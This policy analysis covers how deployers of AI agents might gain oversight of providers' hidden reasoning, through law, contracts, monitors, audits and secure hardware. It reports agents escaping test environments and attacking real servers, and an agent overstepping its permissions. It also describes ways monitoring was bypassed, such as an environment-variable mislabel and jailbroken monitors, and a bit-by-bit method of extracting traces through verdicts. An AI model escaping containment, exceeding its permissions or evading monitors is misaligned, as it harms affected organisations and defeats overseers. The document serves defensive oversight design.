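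Under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code for complying with the Act, companies that signed the transparency chapter promise to answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that chapter in 2025, while SpaceXSI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The shop could use this promise to ask which kinds of permission breach the provider has seen in coding agents, since that concerns the model's limitations.

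### Monitorability reports and the Commission's inquiries

Information about how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Next Web notes that the Code turns the reporting Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called for in 2025 into a filing to that office. Signatories with the most capable models submit a report on each one, which must include information that bears on whether safety measures still work. The Code's example is a chain of thought that people find harder to read, which seems to be the case with GPT-6 Astra.

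Deployers don't receive these reports. Under the Code, signatories publish summaries only where necessary, and the Act binds the AI Office to confidentiality. The Office itself may not get comparable figures. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. The same is probably true of monitorability. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that these were decisions. An overseer who reads that a model is "adequately monitorable" would therefore need to know who chose the threshold.

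The Commission can demand more than the reports contain. Since August it has had the power to require documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections. Euronews reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

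Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. Others read the exemption more narrowly. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo concluding that the Act applies, with few exceptions, to AI systems that companies use internally. The exemption also seems a poor fit for an agent that breaks into another company's servers, since it is meant for research that has not yet left the laboratory. Whatever the outcome, the documents would go to the Commission, and a deployer would learn only what the Commission published.

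The AI Act also gives little weight to how a provider runs a model after training it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings the strictest duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* points out that this threshold excludes computation during use. A provider can therefore make a model more capable, or a summariser less informative, without changing the training total that triggers these duties.

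### The American state laws

Laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) require developers of frontier models to report certain safety incidents to state authorities (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety frameworks.

| Law | In force | Incident reports | What a deployer can read |
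|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | To the state, within 15 days | Safety frameworks and a report with each new model |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | To the state, within 72 hours | Safety frameworks |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | To the state | Safety frameworks |

In all three states, a deployer gets the same information as any member of the public. The reports California requires on new models cover intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets. The incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so the shop couldn't get one by asking the state. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

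Most of the incidents are far more serious than the settings edit. California's definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that deceives a deployer's monitor doesn't meet that definition, even if it does so at hundreds of companies.

LaRoche also points out that the laws require a report but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. This gap affects deployers indirectly, because a provider could report an incident on time and still delete the reasoning traces that would explain it.

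Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, required the developer of a high-risk system to give deployers documentation on the system's known limitations, how the developer had evaluated it and how to monitor it in use. If the developer learned that the system had probably caused discrimination, it had to tell all known deployers within 90 days. No other law described here requires developers to warn every customer in this way. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 while they debated a rewrite, so a deployer should check the current text before relying on any of this. Even the original version covered only discrimination in decisions such as lending and hiring, so it would not have helped the shop.

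### A bank that screens loan applications

Suppose a bank in the EU builds an agent on a closed model. The agent reads a consumer's loan application, looks up the applicant in a credit register, and approves the loan, refuses it or refers it to staff. The provider returns at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

What the provider owes the bank depends on how the bank obtained the agent.

| How the bank got the agent | The bank's role | What it can claim |
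|---|---|---|
| Bought a finished loan-screening product | Deployer | Instructions for use from the vendor |
| Repurposed a general assistant | System provider and deployer | Documentation, known failures and technical access, unless the supplier ruled out high-risk uses |
| Built it on a model's API | System provider and deployer | A written supply agreement and the Annex XII documentation |

This bank is in the last row, so it has to write the Article 13 instructions itself. The article gives the bank no information beyond what it already had or could get from the provider by other means.

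The bank can meet several duties with its own logs. It can save every application, register lookup, decision and unprocessed API response for at least six months. It can name the staff who review referred cases and record how often they overrule the agent. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that many companies have a retention policy but can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. So the bank should occasionally check that its staff can reconstruct the decision on an old application. As a financial institution, it can satisfy the Act's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial law.

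The deployer needs the provider's help with other duties. It must assess the agent's effect on applicants' fundamental rights before first using it, and the provider knows more about the model's weaknesses. It must keep the agent accurate, which is difficult if the model changes without notice. It may also have to explain a refusal, because Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by such decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

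Data protection law already imposes a similar duty when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that pleads trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. However, the ruling doesn't entitle the bank to the trace, and a bank that never received the trace can't show it to a court.

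The bank can still build an explanation from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent refuses a nurse on a temporary contract. The bank replays the application 20 times in a test environment, and the agent refuses it 18 times. When the bank changes only the contract, to a permanent one, the agent refuses 5 times out of 20, so the contract clearly mattered. When it changes only the surname, the agent refuses 17 times. That gives no sign of ethnic bias but doesn't rule it out, because 20 replays could easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points. To look for bias, the bank should repeat the surname test on thousands of applications.

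Financial law may help the bank more than the AI Act does. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contracts with digital service suppliers must require the supplier to help when an incident occurs, free or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit. Lending is plausibly such a function, which would give the bank rights that the shop doesn't have. However, the rules don't mention reasoning traces, and a provider may dispute how far an inspection goes.

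### Whether unmonitorable AI undermines accountability

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capabilities must not reduce scrutability, people's ability to examine what a system is doing. It starts from the incidents of the summer and calls the attack on Hugging Face a "conspiracy".

The law might need an agent's reasoning to establish a conspiracy, which requires an agreement and a shared purpose. Outsiders could discuss the agents' purposes in that case only because OpenAI let investigators read the traces. Other offences also depend on what someone knew or meant. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. When no human did, the agent's reasoning may be the nearest thing to evidence of intent. Access to that reasoning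 would also help test an earlier proposal by O'Keefe et al. (2025) that developers design agents that refuse to break the law for the people they serve, because whether an agent has broken a law can depend on its purpose as well as its actions.

The best reply is that the law already works without direct access to people's thoughts. Courts infer intent from conduct, and employers pay for much of the harm their employees do, whatever the employees were thinking. The bank's replays could reveal discrimination without the agent's reasoning. A reasoning trace can also mislead a court. For example, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its targets were simulated when they were real. On this view, legislators should make companies liable for what their agents do and worry less about why the agents do it.

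Existing liability rules may not be enough to do that. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, partly addresses the problem. An injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the directive protects only individuals who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data. It doesn't help an applicant who was refused a loan, or a bank that wants to recover its costs from the provider.

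The reply is convincing about compensating victims but weaker about who should ultimately pay and how to prevent a repeat. If the agent wrongly refuses 200 applicants, the bank can compensate them without knowing the cause. But who should ultimately pay and what needs fixing depend on whether the fault lay in the bank's instructions or the model's training, and the provider holds much of the evidence. If a court could presume the model was at fault whenever the provider withheld that evidence, the provider would have a reason to keep the traces and produce them in a dispute.

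## Designing access for overseers

The shop has no legal right to its agent's reasoning, so it can get access only if the provider agrees. Researchers and outside evaluators have sought such agreements for years, and the terms they have obtained suggest what a provider might accept from a deployer.

### Early proposals

Structured access means giving selected people specific kinds of access to a model or its records, under set conditions, without making either public. *Structured access* (2022) introduced the term. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager studied what kinds of access outside researchers need. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their work to support the claim that APIs lacked the depth and flexibility needed for much research and evaluation.

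*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or activations, and white-box access covers the whole model, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access gives the evaluator background information, such as the training data and the results of internal tests.

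They argue that black-box tests can reveal a fault but can't establish that a model lacks one. To show that a model doesn't pander to users' politics, for example, an evaluator using black-box tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If a classifier couldn't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones using the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence, because the model would have no basis for treating them differently.

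The paper came out before providers began hiding reasoning, so a customer of a closed reasoning model now sees less than a black-box tester normally saw at the time.

Providers resist deeper access because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes, it brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system. Casper and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers and letting evaluators run their analyses through an interface. In one version, evaluators get full access to a mock model, develop their tests on it and submit them to run on the real one. Evaluators might still be able to reconstruct the model from some combinations of weights and activations, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

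### What outside overseers get today

In METR's experiment with hidden side jobs, OpenAI asked that only its own models read GPT-5's reasoning, so METR couldn't find out whether another company's model would have judged that reasoning differently.

Evaluators have since begun working inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first such assessment, in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, mislabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring. The system also missed calls made by sub-agents, and basic jailbreaks worked against the monitors. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an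 evaluator with only API access would probably have missed it.

The second was the investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. The evaluators had planned two days on site and needed six, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A deployer that has read only a provider's public claims about its monitors should allow for the possibility that they may be weaker than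 those claims suggest.

METR had much more information in November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

| Assessment in 2026 | What the evaluators had | The provider's control over publication |
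|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | Part of the live monitoring system, for three weeks | The published report omits some context without marking each omission |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | About 1,300 transcripts, but no access to the main model | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact or veto the review, and did neither |
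| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November | The private report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk teams. He also proposed that a company could redact material such as commercially sensitive or security-sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These assessments mainly cover the models and agents that a company uses itself, so a deployer learns how good the provider's monitoring is but nothing about the deployer's own agent.

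In July, AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI and Anthropic then published separate analyses. AISI's access to reasoning varies by company, since it has had full traces for some Claude models but not for GPT-5.

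Apollo Research has proposed that evaluators also test checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. Charnock and colleagues explain that a model can show signs of scheming midway through training that are no longer visible in the released version. In OpenAI's o3, for example, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. Evaluators could query checkpoints through an API while training continues, or start by supplying tests for the developer to run.

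### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need to talk to staff who can explain the records. A dispute at OpenAI has made it less clear how freely staff can do this. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni are listed first and second on the 2025 paper that urged developers to preserve monitorability.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no specifics.

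Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also say they fear that communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urge OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors into the company.

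Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right without knowing what information the three shared. Either way, OpenAI's staff now have reason to be cautious when an evaluator asks them a question. An access agreement can help by stating which staff may answer and what they may discuss.

### Full traces under contract

A deployer needs evidence about its own agent's runs, preferably while they are in progress. Receiving the full traces is the most direct way to get it. The provider would verify the deployer's identity, agree on terms with it for storing and reusing the text, and turn on full traces for that account. The deployer's monitor would then read each trace as it arrived.

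If the provider sent the reasoning trace to the deployer, the deployer would learn everything in it, and so would anyone who broke into the deployer's systems. The deployer would also have to trust that the provider was sending the real text. Anthropic offered this arrangement in 2025, so it is worth asking for.

A provider might prefer the terms OpenAI gave METR, which allow only OpenAI's models to read the traces. Similar terms would stop the deployer from passing the traces to a rival's model, but the monitor would have to be one of the provider's own models, and it might adopt the agent's viewpoint, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in the Hugging Face investigation.

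### The deployer's monitor on the provider's servers

The trace could instead stay with the provider while the deployer's monitor goes to it:

1. The shop develops its monitor on traces from an open-weight model, which take the place of Casper and colleagues' mock model.
2. It gives the provider the monitor's instructions and a list of what the agent may do.
3. At the end of each run, or before each risky tool call, the shop sends the original ticket and the provider runs the monitor on the full trace.
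4. The provider returns only "flag" or "clear".

This would combine the provider's evidence about the agent's reasoning with the shop's knowledge of what it had allowed. The shop would know which run to investigate, but not why the monitor raised an alarm.

The shop would have to reveal its rules to the provider, which might then train its models, even by accident, to avoid setting off customers' monitors. Bucknall, Trager and a co-author have argued that outside evaluation of proprietary systems needs mutual privacy, and monitoring needs it too. The shop would also have to trust the provider to run the monitor as submitted. The shop could test this by occasionally giving the agent an impossible task in a sealed environment and checking whether the monitor's verdict changes when the agent cheats.

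### How much a verdict gives away

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so verdicts on 10,000 runs carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. One 20,000-token trace, at about four characters per token, takes up about 80 kilobytes, about 64 times as much.

The verdicts usually reveal less than this because most of them are predictable. If a monitor flags a share p of runs, each verdict provides an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. When p is 2%, that is about 0.14 bits per verdict, or about 177 bytes for 10,000 verdicts.

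More detailed answers carry more:

| What the provider returns for each run | Most it can carry | For 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 1.25 kilobytes |
| A score from 0 to 100 | 6.7 bits | 8.3 kilobytes |
| One of 8 categories and one of 100 steps | 9.6 bits | 12.1 kilobytes |
| A 50-word explanation | About 300 bytes | 3 megabytes |
| The full trace | About 80 kilobytes | 800 megabytes |

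The option in the third row is probably the best trade-off. With an answer like "Permission breach, step 14", the shop's team could go straight to the settings edit, and 10,000 such answers would contain less than a sixth as much information as one trace.

These limits depend on the number of verdicts, and a customer might ask for many on the same run. A dishonest customer could submit a monitor that flags the run if the first bit of the trace is 1, then another for the second bit, and so on. After 640,000 verdicts, the customer would have the whole 80-kilobyte trace. The provider therefore has to cap the number of verdicts per run. It should also return them at fixed times, because the time a monitor takes can reveal information about the trace too.

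### Why verdicts could still help a copier

The calculation puts an upper bound on how much of the trace's text can leak, but a few bits can be very useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn only from whether each attempt was right.

Suppose someone trying to copy the provider's model collects 10,000 of its answers, 60% of them correct, and submits a "monitor" that reports whether the model checked each answer in its reasoning. The verdicts take one bit each, or 1.25 kilobytes in total. If 5,000 answers pass and 90% of those are correct, the copier can discard the rest and train a student model on data with 10% errors instead of 40%.

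Verdicts could also help copiers improve the traces they reconstruct from answers and summaries. Three yes-or-no questions about the hidden trace could be enough to pick out the closest of eight candidate reconstructions. If the monitor accepts text from the customer, a copier could use the monitor to grade a student model's attempts against the hidden reasoning.

Copiers can often check code and mathematics automatically, so verdicts would help them most on tasks that can't be checked this way. A provider could reduce the risk by allowing only questions about misconduct. For example, it matters a great deal to the shop whether the agent considered the limits of its permission, but the answer would teach a student model very little about programming.

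### Alerts from the provider's monitors

The provider could send deployers some of the alerts its own monitors already produce. For each flagged run, after filtering out obvious false alarms, the provider would send a named contact at the deployer the request identifier, the type of problem and the step where it occurred. The alerts OpenAI has described go to its own teams, so a deployer would have to ask whether its provider will share its alerts.

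The shop would learn that the run broke the provider's rules, but those rules don't cover what the shop allows its agent to do. For example, a monitor might flag an agent attacking a server but miss an ordinary-looking change to a login limit. The shop would also depend on the provider to monitor enough runs and send alerts quickly.

Alerts contain little of the trace, but they could teach a criminal customer how to avoid detection. A provider could reasonably send alerts only to customers whose identity it has checked, and withhold those about a customer's own misuse.

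### Records for use after an incident

The encrypted reasoning blocks that the shop already stores could serve as sealed records. With each response, the provider would send a hash computed from the trace and some random data. After an incident, the shop would send back the blocks from that run. The provider would decrypt them and return the text with the random data, and the shop would recompute the hash to check that the text was unchanged. If the provider is allowed to redact passages, it would need to send a separate hash for each part of the trace so that the shop could still check the unredacted parts.

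Only a few traces would leave the provider, and the design works even when the provider keeps no copy of the run. But the shop has to trust the provider to keep the decryption keys, and the hash can't prove that the model produced the text. The shop would also get the explanation only after someone had noticed that something had gone wrong.

If the provider holds the records, the deployer also depends on how well the provider searches them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had reached real systems during tests. The scan found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. A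 deployer should therefore request every record of its agent from a given period, not only those the provider considers relevant.

### Third-party audits

An auditor working inside the provider could plant known bad runs, count how many the monitors catch, read a sample of traces and report the results to customers. The shop would learn how far to trust the provider's monitoring, but it would rarely learn anything about its own agent. Still, one audit could serve thousands of deployers that could never negotiate access themselves.

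Auditors see a lot of information that would be useful to competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, activity logs and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI developers regularly hire from one another.

The shop has to trust the auditor's independence and hope the findings stay true. Few evaluators are qualified, and providers often change their monitoring. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes a similar proposal by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, in which providers would publish summary indicators and give the complete data to a designated auditor, such as a national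 AI safety institute.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. The processor also signs a hash of the program, so an outsider can check which program is running.

The shop and the provider would first agree on the monitor's code. The provider would load it into the sealed area, and the shop would check that the signed hash of the loaded code matched the hash of the agreed code. The monitor would read the traces inside the sealed area and output only verdicts. The shop would learn no more, and could leak no more, than if the provider ran an ordinary monitor on its own servers, but it could verify which program ran instead of having to trust the provider.

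The deployer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. A dishonest provider could also feed the monitor a harmless trace from another run, unless the model itself ran in secure hardware that signed each trace. Cloud companies already rent out machines with secure processors, but a deployer has to ask whether its provider would run a monitor on them.

### Choosing among the designs

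| Design | What the deployer learns | What could leak | Who needs to be trusted | Nearest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | All the written reasoning | The same | The deployer to protect the text; the provider to send the real trace | Anthropic's 2025 offer through its sales team |
| Hosted monitor | A verdict on each run, by the deployer's rules | A few bits per run; the deployer's rules | The provider to run the monitor faithfully | METR's GPT-5 experiment |
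| Alerts | Which runs broke the provider's rules | Hints for evading the monitor | The provider's coverage and judgement | OpenAI's monitoring of Astra |
| Sealed records | The agent's stated reasons, after an incident | A few traces | The provider to keep the keys and decrypt honestly | Transcripts that OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR |
| Audit | How reliable the provider's monitoring is | Whatever the auditor passes on | The auditor | METR's work at Anthropic |
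| Secure hardware | The same as a hosted monitor | The same as a hosted monitor | The chip's manufacturer | Secure machines for rent |

The shop should ask for sealed records first. They cost the provider little and would let the shop answer its main question about the settings edit. Alerts would be a useful addition because the provider has already paid for the monitors. A bank whose agent makes thousands of decisions a day has more reason to press for a hosted monitor, and financial law may already give it audit rights. Full traces would be best for monitoring, but they are the hardest to obtain and become less valuable as models write down less of their reasoning.

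### Figures to request from the provider

A deployer that has to rely on the provider's monitor needs to know how well the whole process works, from the flag to the person who acts on it. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies report four figures and make their tests realistic. The recommendations concern agents that providers use internally, but a deployer can request the same information about its own traffic:

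- the share of runs that the provider monitors, for each type of use
- the share of synthetic attacks (invented records of harmful runs) that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection
- a description of the synthetic attacks, so that the deployer can judge whether they resemble real ones.

Suppose a provider monitors 99% of runs and its monitor flags 80% of synthetic attacks. Later filters pass on half of the flagged attacks, and reviewers escalate 70% of those they receive. The whole process then catches 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70, or about 28% of attacks. Reporting only the 80% would be very misleading.

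GovAI found this kind of gap. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor catches everything employees have flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. Later filters can remove nearly all flagged transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a company whose monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends about 50 of them to human reviewers.

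High overall coverage can also hide an important gap. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but its reasoning monitors didn't run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, as Charnock and colleagues note. The shop should therefore ask specifically about monitoring coverage for coding agents with write access.

Overseers also need timely access. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents about 30 minutes after they act, by which time an agent may have merged its code. Help Net Security also warns that after a model update, the monitor still applies standards written for the old model, so overseers need new figures after every update.

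The shop should also ask how many synthetic attacks the provider used. If 20 of 25 reached a reviewer, the rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. If the shop will receive alerts, it also needs the false alarm rate to decide how many people to assign to them.

### A checklist for the contract

A small customer won't get all of this, since providers largely set their own terms, but it can learn from a refusal which gaps it has to cover itself. If the customer buys through a reseller, the contract should bind both the reseller and the model's developer.

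- **Signals.** List the fields the API will return, and require notice before the provider changes the model, the summariser or a default setting.
- **Traces.** State who may read them, with which models, where the deployer may store them and when it must delete them. Forbid the deployer to train models on them, and forbid the provider to train on the deployer's alarms.
- **Hosted monitors.** Set the permitted questions, the number of verdicts per run and the deployer's right to test the monitor with staged runs. Require the provider to keep the deployer's rules confidential.
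- **Alerts.** Name the failures they cover, the contact who receives them and the longest acceptable delay.
- **Incident records.** Fix how long the provider must keep its records and decryption keys, and how many days it has to answer a request. Require all records from the period in question, with a label wherever the provider has removed something.
- **Monitoring figures.** Require GovAI's figures for the deployer's type of agent every quarter and after each model update.
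- **Audits.** Let an independent evaluator test the monitors that cover customers' traffic. Limit redactions to agreed grounds, require the report to disclose them, and give the provider no veto.
- **Staff.** Name the provider's employees who may answer questions from the deployer or the evaluator, and protect those who answer in good faith.
- **Other customers' incidents.** Require a warning, without names, when the same model has caused similar harm elsewhere.
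- **Disputes.** Choose a neutral expert who can read a disputed trace in confidence, and say what the provider owes if it has deleted the trace.
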